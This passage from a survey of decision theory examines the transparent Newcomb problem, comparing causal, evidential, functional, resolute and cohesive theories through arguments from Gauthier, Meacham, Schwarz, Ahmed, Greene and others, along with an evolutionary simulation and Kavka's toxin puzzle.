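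Gauthier's later view, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), treats threats and promises differently. As Greene describes it, carrying out a plan is rational only if doing so leaves one better off than if one had never committed to the plan. Carrying out a suicidal threat that has failed doesn't meet this condition, but keeping a promise often does, because without the promise there would have been no agreement.

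A one-boxer who sees the million also meets the condition. She leaves with $1,000,000, and would probably have left with $1,000 if she had never been committed to one-boxing. But she could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes now. Gauthier still has to explain why she should compare her winnings with what she would have had without the commitment, rather than with what she could get by abandoning it.

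### Resolutions and critical points

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), an agent resolves to follow the plan with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities she holds when she makes the resolution. She later carries out the plan because she resolved to. Unlike the drugged man in Schelling's Case, she knows what she is doing and does it intentionally.

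In the transparent problem, someone who hears about the predictor before it examines her can resolve to one-box if the large box is full. Under McClennen's theory of resolute choice, she should then leave the $1,000 when she sees the million. But Greene notes that in the usual story the chooser learns of the prediction only when she is offered the boxes. She has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory, like CDT, recommends taking both, and she does. A very good predictor would foresee this and would probably leave the large box empty.

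In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher criticises Gauthier's formulation and offers another. Fisher's theory assesses dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the chooser visits the predictor. Gauthier doesn't specify a time for this assessment. Fisher's theory also doesn't require the chooser to have made any resolution. If the critical point is the same when the boxes are transparent, the best disposition includes leaving the $1,000 when the other box is visibly full, and the chooser should act on that disposition.

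Fisher doesn't think that intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. This is more promising than arguing that a theory is true because believing it has good consequences. However, people use the notion both to decide which traits to encourage in themselves and their children and to advise someone facing a choice. A two-boxer could accept Fisher's theory for the first purpose and CDT for the second.

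The critical point is harder to place if the predictor made its forecast before the chooser was born. Her disposition could not have caused the prediction, although something earlier may have caused both. Greene thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides.

### Meacham's cohesive theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She doesn't need willpower or foresight, and she need not have made any actual plan or resolution.

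One case that motivates the theory involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so he finishes within two minutes. God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but any finite number is harmless. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she should take every one, and she is expelled. A theory that ranks whole plans can permit her to take the first hundred pieces and stop.

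Meacham calls these plans *comprehensive strategies*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that the agent might face, where a decision problem includes what she believes at the time. It is therefore a policy for her whole life, and it can include different responses to a full box and an empty one. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) u(w)

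Here w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its utility, and ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows CS. The supposition can be evidential or causal. For the initial degrees of belief, Meacham prefers the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence at all, which philosophers call *ur-priors*, to the first beliefs she ever had. Apart from this, the formula is very close to Dai's revised rule for updateless decision theory.

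The evidential version recommends one-boxing in front of a full box. Judged by the initial probabilities, a strategy of leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that the agent will find a million, and what she sees later doesn't change the ranking. (In Meacham's own version of the case, the predictor refuses to play with anyone it cannot predict, and leaves the box empty for people who would one-box only if it was full. His chooser must therefore be willing to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box as well.)

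The causal version gives a less definite answer, as Greene shows using the opaque problem. If the prediction has not been made yet, adopting a one-boxing strategy would cause the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $999,000 more than a two-boxing strategy. If the prediction has already been made, one-boxing costs $1,000. Someone with no evidence doesn't know the date, so she has to weigh these possibilities. With an almost perfect predictor, one-boxing is better only if she assigns a probability of more than about 0.1% to the prediction being in the future. Greene doubts that there is a definite probability she ought to assign. The same difficulty arises with transparent boxes, although the threshold can be lower because a strategy of one-boxing only if the box is full costs nothing when the box is empty.

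Meacham ranks strategies directly, so he doesn't have to infer that an act is rational from the value of the disposition behind it. Schelling's Case is no problem for him, because the best strategy might include taking the drug but would not include burning the manuscripts. He assesses how good it would be to follow a strategy, and ignores the chance that the agent will fail to do so.

Meacham admits that this has a drawback. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar, but she thinks she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go.

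Meacham also replies to people who ask why an agent should be guided by her initial beliefs when she now knows more. He says that if they assume the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs, they have assumed the standard theory. He argues for cohesive theories because they give intuitively correct advice where the standard theories lead agents to disaster. This argument gives little support to one-boxing when the agent can see that the box is full, since he lists that choice among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version.

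| Theory | What it ranks | Probabilities it uses | Advice on seeing the full box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauthier (1986) | Dispositions | Those from an earlier time, which he doesn't specify | One-box, if that time is before the prediction |
| McClennen | Plans | Those held when the agent made her resolution | One-box if she resolved to before the prediction, otherwise two-box |
| Fisher | Dispositions | Those at the critical point | One-box, if that point is before the prediction |
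| Meacham, evidential version | Comprehensive strategies | Initial ones, on the evidence that she follows the strategy | One-box |
| Meacham, causal version | Comprehensive strategies | Initial ones, for what following the strategy would cause | Depends on how likely it is that the prediction lies ahead |

### Does rationality require following through?

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing without ranking dispositions by their payoffs. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions must largely fit together over time, and that a decision is rational only if it fits them too. The predictor examines this psychological background, which later produces the choice, so the background is a common cause of the choice and the contents of the large box. On this account, two-boxers mistakenly treat the choice as a separate event that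 happens after everything else is settled.

They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through doesn't cause a good shot, because the ball has already left the club. But a golfer who intends to stop her swing on contact, to spare a sore shoulder, will not hit the ball well, so she can't reliably hit a good shot without following through.

The comparison explains why the choice and the prediction go together, but not why coherence favours one box. Someone who has always intended to take both boxes, and then does, is also coherent. Viger and colleagues argue for one-boxing by adding that the player wants as much money as possible, and that being disposed to take one box and then doing so is the only reliable way to get the million. They accept that if the player fell ill and a friend whom the predictor had never examined took her place, the friend should take both boxes.

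They discuss transparent boxes at the end of the paper as the "look-first scenario" and argue that it is inconsistent because of the circle in the actual-choice rule, under which no prediction can come true for a player who always does the opposite of what was predicted. They suppose that the predictor chooses at random for a player who would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one, which gives her an average of $500,500. They add in a footnote that always one-boxing is still the best strategy if there are few enough contrary players.

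The full-box rule avoids the circle, so the argument from coherence still has to deal with a chooser who is looking at the million.

It helps her less than it helps a player with a closed box. That player doesn't know what is in the large box, and Viger and colleagues advise her to take it alone and trust that the predictor foresaw this. A player who can see the million has nothing to take on trust. They also hold that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, she would almost certainly have received only $1,000, because her earlier psychology would have been different and the predictor would have noticed. That may be true of the player who sees the million, but it describes a different past, in which her large box would have been empty.

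If she came in firmly intending to leave the $1,000, coherence can still give her a reason to do so. Taking it would mean abandoning that intention, although she has learned nothing she hadn't allowed for when she formed it. A chooser who came in with no intention, or who had planned to take both boxes, has no such reason.

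## Imagining many choosers: what a comparison of winnings shows

There is a simpler argument for leaving the $1,000 behind, which needs no account of plans or intentions. One finds out which people end up with the most money and does what they do. The many-choosers heuristic turns this into a procedure:

1. Imagine a large number of people facing the same problem.
2. Sort them into groups by what they would do.
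3. Work out the average winnings of each group.
4. Do what the members of the richest group do.

*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* describes a case in which the reader's two trillion closest friends face Newcomb's problem. Half are one-boxers, half are two-boxers, and the predictor makes one mistake in a trillion. With a closed box, all but one of the one-boxers become millionaires, and all but one of the two-boxers get $1,000. The author asks which group the reader would rather belong to, then asks the same about transparent boxes, where the one-boxers are again the millionaires. The author thinks almost every argument for preferring EDT to CDT is also an argument for preferring FDT to EDT.

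Gary Drescher made the same comparison in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He said that people who think it rational to leave the $1,000 beside a visible million do better than people who disagree, because those who disagree would never see the million. He admitted that his advice was too counterintuitive to defend decisively in a short talk.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* sorts people by what they would do, using "one-boxer" only as shorthand for an agent who turns out to follow a one-boxing policy. If being a one-boxer were a fixed trait, the chooser would probably know whether she had it, and the "tickle" defence would apply.

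### One crowd, counted in two ways

Suppose 2,000 people visit a predictor that follows the full-box rule and is right about 99% of each group. Half would one-box if they saw the million and two-box if they saw an empty box. The other half would two-box whatever they saw.

| | Would one-box if full, two-box if empty | Would always two-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who see the million | 990 | 10 |
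| What each of them gets | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| People who see an empty box | 10 | 990 |
| What each of them gets | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average for the group | $990,010 | $11,000 |

According to the heuristic, one should join the people who leave the $1,000 behind when they see the million, because they are $979,010 richer on average.

Of the 1,000 people who see the million, 990 leave with $1,000,000 and the ten two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. The 1,000 people who see an empty box all leave with $1,000. So the two-boxers do better among people who see the million, equally well among those who see an empty box, and far worse overall.

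This leaves a chooser who sees the million unsure how to follow the procedure. She has to imagine people facing "the same problem", but that could mean everyone who visits the predictor or only those who see what she sees. She should leave the $1,000 if she counts everyone, and take it if she counts only those who see the million.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, and they can't always resolve them from the figures alone. If a hospital gives a new drug mainly to its sickest patients, the drug may look harmful overall even though it helps both the very sick and the mildly sick. In that case, statisticians should compare patients who were equally ill before treatment. But if a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit.

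The contents of the large box are like the illness when we study the effect of an act, because they are settled before the person acts. But they are like the blood pressure when we study the effect of being someone who would leave the $1,000, because being such a person gets the box filled. So a two-boxer and a one-boxer can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which comparison to use.

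One-boxers win more on average even when the predictor is far from perfect. The two policies break even at an accuracy of about 50.03%, as in the calculation for Gauthier's dispositions, and at 51% one-boxers average $510,490 while two-boxers average $491,000.

### Is the comparison fair?

The heuristic is a practical version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Followers of CDT usually reply that the comparison is unfair. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a forum post by Yudkowsky, a two-boxer says it isn't his fault that the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about it.

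Greene notes that people sometimes attribute this reply to Gibbard and Harper, and to David Lewis in his 1981 article on the argument. He thinks they claimed only that the predictor rewards people for a predicted choice, and that this choice is irrational. The predictor doesn't reward irrationality itself, because it would fill the box for one-boxers whatever their reasons, even if they acted out of habit or misunderstood the rules. Greene concludes that someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational people end up poorer here.

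Drescher compares the two-boxer's complaint to one about an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. He finds the two-boxer's complaint suspect because the chooser, unlike the exam candidate, knows about the rigging and can take it into account. But a candidate who knew about it would write wrong answers even if she followed CDT, because her answers would cause her marks. The transparent problem is more like an exam that the examiner has marked in advance, by forecasting the answers, with the mark written at the top of the paper. Knowing about the rigging helps a candidate who hears of it before the forecast. The dispute is over whether it gives her a reason to write wrong answers once she can read her mark.

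A more careful version of the reply leaves out the talk of irrationality. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, points out that the two groups have different options. A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, whereas a two-boxer who gets $1,000 would otherwise have got nothing, so only the two-boxer took the larger amount available. Schwarz thinks practical rationality is about making the best of the options one has.

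He imagines hosting a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The followers of CDT eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. *Newcomb University* mentions in its notes a similar defence of Professor Causey, who keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets. All the outcomes usually available to someone like him involve a shock, so he need not be embarrassed about choosing the milder one. The paper adds that an opponent could block this defence with a different notion of an available outcome.

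Schwarz's other comparison is with air travel. Everyone who flies first class is rich and most people in economy are not, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket, so it isn't always wise to copy rich people. However, first-class passengers didn't become rich because somebody foresaw which ticket they would buy. The people who see the million did get it because the predictor foresaw that they would leave the $1,000, so copying them is more reasonable. The dinner differs from the transparent problem in a similar way, because the host looks at which theory his guests have endorsed, while the predictor looks at what its visitors would choose.

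Wells objects to the closed-box comparison because the two groups don't have equal opportunities, and he designed the case of the coin and the light to remove that inequality. In the transparent problem the inequality is obvious, since 990 of the one-boxers in the example get a chance at the million and only ten of the two-boxers do. Defenders of one-boxing can answer that the two-boxers had fewer opportunities because of what they would have done with them.

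### What Ahmed says for the one-boxers

Arif Ahmed has argued for one-boxing with a closed box as strongly as anyone. *Newcomb University* quotes a passage in which he says that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. His longer defence is in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Schwarz discusses.

Ahmed grants that, whatever the closed box contains, the chooser would get more by taking both, but he replies that this "looks beside the point". In his view, followers of CDT have only an intuition that it matters how things would have gone if one had acted differently, while imagined repetitions of the problem give overwhelming evidence that people who attend to such things consistently do worse than people who ignore them.

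Schwarz agrees that followers of CDT do worse in one sense. If you could decide, before the prediction, whether to consider what would happen if you acted differently, you should decide not to. He thinks nobody disputes this. But in Newcomb's problem you choose only between boxes, long after the predictor has finished. When a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT face the same contents, the follower of CDT always leaves with $1,000 more. One could just as well say that evidentialists cling to an intuition even when it costs them a guaranteed $1,000.

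Ahmed accepts that two-boxers do better in imaginary repetitions where the contents of the closed box stay the same. But he objects that nobody can justify giving this group of cases special importance without assuming that CDT is right. Schwarz admits that he can't, but adds that neither Ahmed nor the defenders of FDT have a neutral justification for their own ways of grouping the cases.

### When the evidentialists are the poor ones

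The causal decision theorist can give the same reply in both versions of the problem. She says that the rich had better options, whether or not they could see inside both boxes.

An evidentialist is in a harder position, because in the transparent problem she belongs to the group that averages $11,000. Arntzenius used this to turn her own argument against her. In his example of bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, she does worse than a follower of CDT.

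Ahmed answers that an outcome counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. A chooser who sees an empty box can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. A chooser who sees the million can foresee getting $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. In this sense EDT never recommends the act with the foreseeably worse return, although its followers rarely find a million dollars in the box.

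Schwarz accepts the definition but asks why one should judge a theory by it. Applying it means working out the expected return of each act from the agent's evidence at the time, using ordinary conditional probabilities, which is what EDT already requires. The argument from riches to EDT therefore has EDT as one of its premises.

Schwarz concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question in debates between decision theories. Each side treats people as facing "the same choice" if they share whatever its own theory holds fixed. Ahmed groups people who have the same information. Schwarz groups people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the boxes. Under FDT, the group is everyone who meets the predictor, whatever they go on to see.

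He is right that the totals can't establish one of these groupings, but they can still be awkward for someone who was relying on them. Many people take only the closed box because one-boxers get rich, and have no view about conditional probabilities. If that is their reason, they should also leave the $1,000 when they can see the million. If they are unwilling to, they need another reason for one-boxing when the box is closed.

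*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) offers a different reason to doubt that rich one-boxers support EDT. Its argument is that an almost perfect prediction is conceivable only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts. There are then two of her facing the boxes, one real and one simulated. If the simulated chooser takes one box, she causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real one. If the real chooser takes one box, she loses $1,000. Averaged over the two of them, one-boxing is better by:

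(1,000,000 − 1,000) / 2 = $499,500

CDT therefore also recommends one-boxing in this version. If one-boxing appeals to people only when the predictor is almost perfect, and such a predictor must work by simulation, then the appeal of one-boxing doesn't support EDT over CDT.

Similar reasoning would apply to transparent boxes. Under the full-box rule, the simulated chooser also sees a full box, so seeing the million doesn't tell the chooser whether she is the real one or the simulated one. If she gives each possibility an even chance and cares about the real chooser's winnings, CDT favours leaving the $1,000. But this depends on the simulation being detailed enough that she could be the simulated chooser. If the predictor works from a questionnaire and is right 60% of the time, she has no reason to think she might be simulated, although one-boxers still end up much richer than two-boxers.

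### What Greene's experiments vary

Greene thinks the argument over expected utility is a distraction. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are imagining different experiments. In both, the experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures the effect on winnings. The two sides disagree about what she should change.

The experiment with the psychologist's bank deposit varied what people did, and those who took the extra thousand ended up $1,000 richer. Suppose the experimenter now wants to test the effect of people's decision theories, so she assigns each person a theory before the predictor arrives and keeps the rest of the story the same. People whose theory recommends taking one box when they see the million average $990,010, assuming they take both boxes when the million is missing. People whose theory always recommends taking both boxes average $11,000.

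The evidentialists' experiment compares acts while controlling only for things about which the act gives no evidence. The prediction can therefore vary with the act when the box is closed, and one-boxers win more. If the chooser can see the contents, they are already part of her evidence, so the experiment holds them fixed and two-boxers win more.

| What the experimenter varies | What she holds fixed | Better with a closed large box | Better on seeing the million |
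| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Acts | Whatever the act is no evidence about | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Decision theories | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One-boxing | One-boxing |

The verdicts in the rows match those from Schwarz's, Ahmed's and FDT's ways of grouping choosers. But the last row uses only ordinary causation, so someone can favour one-boxing in both versions without accepting either EDT or FDT's account of logical dependence.

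### Success-first decision theory

Greene recommends varying the choosers' decision theories to find out what it is rational to do. He calls a theory that does well in such experiments a success-first theory, and he judges theories by their results instead of deriving them from axioms. On his view, an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it.

His model is Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and if they picked at random, they would match half the time. But a large majority say "heads", so they do much better than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

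The example is a good reason to take results seriously, but it isn't enough to support Greene's position. A player who expects her partner to say "heads" gets the best result at that moment by saying it too. To follow Schelling's rule, she never has to choose the worse of two outcomes she can see.

Greene's main argument is that lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality did so too. If people don't differ in ability, belief or luck, the rational ones ought to do best. This argument has some force against a theory whose followers average $11,000 where others average $990,010. A two-boxer can answer that rationality never costs her anything at the moment of choice, and that she misses out on the million because the predictor can tell she is rational. On the rare occasions when it predicts her choice wrongly,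 she leaves with more than anyone else.

Greene sets three conditions for an experiment to be a fair test. First, the agents' beliefs must be accurate, just as a flu treatment shouldn't be judged by whether it helps someone who wrongly thinks she has flu. This condition matters in Newcomb's problem because Nozick only asked the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't imply anything about who gets rich. Second, the agents must have unlimited powers of calculation. Third, the rewards may depend on what an agent does or would do, but not on which decision theory she uses.

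Schwarz's dinner fails the last condition, and so does a demon that kills followers of CDT. Greene compares the demon case to a drug trial in which somebody poisons all the patients who receive the drug. Newcomb's predictor meets the condition because it fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

Success-first theories don't always recommend what the most fortunate people do. In the smoking lesion case, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. Giving people a different decision theory would not change who has the lesion, so people whose theory tells them to abstain miss the pleasure of smoking and get cancer just as often. Greene's method recommends smoking here and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, whether or not both boxes are transparent.

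He also applies it to a case in which Death predicts which of two cities a person will visit and waits for her there. Ahmed adds an option to the case by letting the person buy a coin for $1 and choose her city by a toss that Death can't predict. Nearly everyone who doesn't buy the coin dies, and half of those who buy it survive, so a theory that recommends buying it is more successful. Greene thinks it less clear that a test of acts would also favor buying it. Going to a city after tossing the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without a toss, apart from the lost dollar.

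Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every fair experiment. If so, a theory's success depends on which problems one includes and how much each counts. A predictor that rewarded people for two-boxing would also meet his three conditions, and one-boxers would do worse with it. So anyone who uses the many-choosers heuristic to choose a theory has to say which problems she expects people to face. Someone using it to choose a box can skip this step only because she already knows which predictor she has met.

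A more basic difficulty is that Greene's experiment starts when a decision theory can be adopted, which must be before the prediction if the theory is to affect it. For a chooser who is already looking at the million, his figures therefore show only which theory it would have been best to have. To conclude anything about whether to take the $1,000, she must also accept his claim that an act is rational when the most successful theory recommends it. Parfit rejects a similar inference from useful dispositions to rational acts, and the experiment doesn't provide a new argument for it.

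### Letting the richer agents multiply

Noah Topper hoped to settle the matter by simulation instead of philosophical argument. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, he put followers of FDT and CDT into a population where those who win more money have more offspring, and had them play the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule. He left out EDT, partly because it is unpopular. Its followers would have earned the same as CDT's, since they also take both boxes.

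The population began with 3,000 agents, half of each type. In every generation each agent met the predictor 100 times. The program then copied 1% of the population, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also mutated 0.1% of the agents by giving them a random type. The small box held 1,000 units, the large box held 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor was 99% accurate.

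An agent who follows FDT one-boxes on seeing a full box and takes the small box if the large one is empty. The expected winnings per meeting are therefore:

FDT: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

CDT: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT took over quickly. Even in a population that began with only CDT agents, it did so within 200 generations, once mutation had introduced a few FDT agents.

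Topper then drew the rewards at random from 1 to 1,000,000 and the predictor's accuracy at random from 50% to 100%. In three of his first six runs, each of 500 generations, FDT quickly came to dominate. The lowest accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%.

His formulas show why it didn't do so every time. Write L for the small reward, H for the large one and p for the accuracy. One-boxing on a full box has the higher expected value only if:

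L / H < 2 − 1/p

At 68.9% accuracy, for instance, the small reward must be less than about 55% of the large one. When the inequality fails, a follower of FDT takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would, and neither has an advantage. If one draws two rewards at random and calls the larger H, the inequality holds about 61% of the time. Three quick victories in six runs is close to what one would expect from the formula alone.

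So FDT could lose this contest only by chance, because its agents either earn more than the CDT agents or behave exactly like them, and the program gives higher earners more offspring. The result confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence about which theory is rational.

Topper's simulation of the prisoner's dilemma is more informative because the agents play against each other. Each receives a signal about its opponent's type, and FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies another FDT agent. When the signals were 90% accurate, FDT spread until it dominated. It also overcame a large initial majority of CDT agents, but only with mutation. Without mutation, the proportions stayed at about nine to one. How well FDT does in this game depends on how many others follow it, so watching the population change is informative. In the transparent Newcomb problem, every agent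 faces the predictor alone, and the average winnings already determine which type will spread.

The simulation's result also depends on having all agents compete for offspring on their total winnings, whatever they saw in the boxes. If agents competed only with those who had seen the same contents, CDT would have the advantage, even with the same predictor and payoffs. Among agents with a full box, followers of CDT would earn 11,000 and followers of FDT 10,000, while everyone with an empty box would earn 1,000. Topper's rule is more natural for finding out which type would spread in a population, but a chooser who can already see the million wants to know what to do with the boxes in front of her.

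## Can an agent choose to be one of those who are rewarded?

Two-boxers accept that people who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box end up much richer than people who would take it, but they hold that a chooser can do nothing about this once she is looking at the million. Whether they are right depends on when she makes up her mind and on what it means to choose the kind of agent one is.

### Before the examination, before looking and after looking

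Suppose a chooser knows the rules and can fix in advance what she will do if she sees that the large box is full. If it is empty, she will take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

If she commits to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, she causes it to expect one-boxing. Her average winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,010, so both CDT and EDT recommend committing, even if it costs several hundred thousand dollars.

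After the examination, but before she looks, the two theories disagree about whether she should fix her choice. According to CDT, she can no longer affect what is in the large box, so fixing her choice can only cost her the $1,000 she would otherwise take along with a full large box. According to EDT, she should still fix her choice, because the predictor probably foresaw that she would, so doing it is strong evidence that the large box is full. The evidence is much weaker if the predictor could not have foreseen it, for example because the offer to fix her choice comes unexpectedly from a stranger the predictor knew nothing about.

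| When she fixes her choice to one-box if full | Value according to CDT | Value according to EDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the examination | Gain of $979,010 | Gain of $979,010 |
| After the examination, before looking | Loss of $1,000 if the box is full | Gain of $979,010 |
| After seeing the million | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $1,000 |

A follower of FDT has no reason to fix her choice at any of these moments, since she will leave the $1,000 anyway.

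In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess accepts the causalist's advice both before and after the predictor studies the agent. She should commit herself to one-boxing if it has not yet studied her, and take both boxes if it has. He draws the line at the moment when the predictor gains the information it will use. If it studied her last year and makes its forecast tomorrow, she is already too late to influence the forecast.

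According to Burgess, one-boxing can still look attractive after that point because people associate it with a good outcome, based on evidence they would have only if they one-boxed. While they deliberate, that evidence is hypothetical, and the evidence they actually have always favours two-boxing. Hypothetical evidence about what is in the box is even less useful to a chooser who can see the million.

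### Binding

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) discusses binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a later course of action. Ulysses needed something like it when he sailed past the Sirens, because he expected their song to distort his wishes. Binding can also help people whose wishes never change and who remain perfectly rational.

Making a resolution isn't enough. In the story of Satan's apple, Eve might announce that she will take the first million pieces and then stop. If she can't bind herself, she can still take the next piece, and taking it will still seem better than refusing it. A chooser who merely resolves to leave the $1,000 will have the same problem when she sees the million dollars.

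She could use a deposit to strengthen her resolution. Before the examination, she gives a lawyer $1,001, which he will return only if she one-boxes. When she sees the million, taking both boxes would gain her an extra $1,000 but forfeit the deposit, so one-boxing leaves her $1 better off. She can still decide which boxes to take, and one-boxing is now rational under CDT, but only because she has changed the payoffs. Stricter binding leaves the payoffs unchanged and removes the later decision.

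According to Schwarz, a chooser who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without considering what it now knows or wants. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would do this if she heard about the predictor in time. She would then one-box without deciding to, because by then she would no longer be deciding anything. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, although a rational agent may end up doing so.

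Arntzenius and colleagues don't think that being unable to bind herself makes a chooser irrational. They say that such people may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham draws from this the general principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

The principle would help EDT with transparent boxes. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will do so before she looks, and will usually find the million. Followers who can't bind themselves will usually find an empty box, but the principle excuses EDT for that. It doesn't excuse CDT if the predictor made its forecast before the chooser was born, since she can then never influence the forecast.

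Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an older defence of decision theories, according to which a bad result doesn't matter if it arises only for agents who can't choose at random. Schwarz has some sympathy for both defences. But most people can neither bind themselves nor randomise perfectly, and they still need advice about what to do in front of the boxes.

Extra willpower wouldn't help a committed follower of CDT either. Meacham distinguishes being able to stick to any plan from having an additional option, such as a machine that will carry out the plan. Someone who can stick to any plan but always acts as CDT recommends will get the same outcome as she would without that ability. If she used her willpower to leave the $1,000, she would no longer be acting as CDT recommends.

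### The deliberation that the predictor modelled

According to Schwarz, an earlier self chooses and a later self obeys. Yudkowsky and Soares think the later self can make the choice. The predictor made its forecast by modelling how the chooser would reason on seeing a full box, and she is now reasoning about one. They therefore think she should ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?"

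The only part of the agent's character that matters to the prediction is the choice this reasoning leads her to make. If it leads her to take one box, an accurate model of it led to the same choice. She therefore doesn't need to acquire a new character first, or to wish she had committed herself to one box last week.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to a two-boxer who says that she would love to be the kind of person who gets the million but can't change what kind of person she is. They point out that an agent may be unable to choose which decision procedure she runs and still be able to choose what she does. The predictor fills the large box for anyone it expects to one-box, so to be that kind of person, she only has to leave the small box.

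But a chooser who sees the million will get it whether she takes one box or both. If she takes both, she also gets the $1,000, and the predictor will have misjudged her. Leaving the $1,000 would show that the predictor was right about her, but she doesn't need to do that to get the million. Her deliberation may well match the one the predictor modelled, but she can still ask why that should matter to her now.

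Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an argument from precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would both precommit to one-boxing if they had enough warning. If that is rational, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had precommitted. Precommitting takes foresight and can use up resources, and a follower of FDT gets the same result without precommitting.

The two-boxer can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because binding oneself helps only if it happens early enough to cause a favourable prediction.

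Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and that CDT doesn't. A follower of CDT who expected to meet many predictors would want to stop using it with predictors that had not yet examined her but keep using it with those that had. She might then leave $1,000 beside one full box in the morning and take $1,000 from beside another in the afternoon, only because the second predictor had examined her before she made the change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency and call it rational.

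Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory by imagining the news that a beloved daughter follows it. They think this would be wonderful news, since people like her get more of what they want, and that it would be strange to hope one's child never learned the correct theory of rationality. But a parent's hopes may also depend on timing. Before the predictor examines the daughter, a parent who cares about her winnings hopes that she is a one-boxer. If the same parent later sees that her box is full, he hopes that she will take both.

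### Intending to drink a toxin

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar problem in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your bank account by morning, and you are free to change your mind about drinking.

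By the afternoon, you can check your balance, just as a chooser can look through the glass. Drinking will make you ill and won't change the balance, so you will have no reason to drink. Kavka argued that a rational person would know this tonight, and so could not intend to drink.

The difficulty is that the billionaire pays for the intention, while an intention normally depends on reasons for the act. Beliefs are similar. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that it is raining, you have a good reason to want the belief, but no more evidence of rain than before. Likewise, the million gives you a reason to want the intention to drink, but it doesn't make drinking any more sensible tomorrow. (Gauthier disagreed, holding that if you have sincerely formed the intention, drinking is the rational way to carry it through.)

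The predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem is easier to satisfy than the billionaire in one way, because it doesn't require any intention beforehand. A chooser who has never heard of the problem can still get the million if an argument for one-boxing would persuade her when she saw the full box. She would get nothing from the billionaire, who pays only for what she intends at midnight.

The predictor is harder to satisfy than the billionaire in another way. Someone who managed to form the intention at midnight but changed their mind the next morning would keep the billionaire's money without having to drink. This usually fails with the predictor, because it also forecasts changes of mind.

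### Deciding early enough

Wolfgang Spohn was an ardent two-boxer for many years, but he came to think that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains how. Decision theorists usually represent what the agent does with a single node in their causal diagrams. Spohn uses two, one for the decision and one for the act, because a decision can have effects that don't run through the act.

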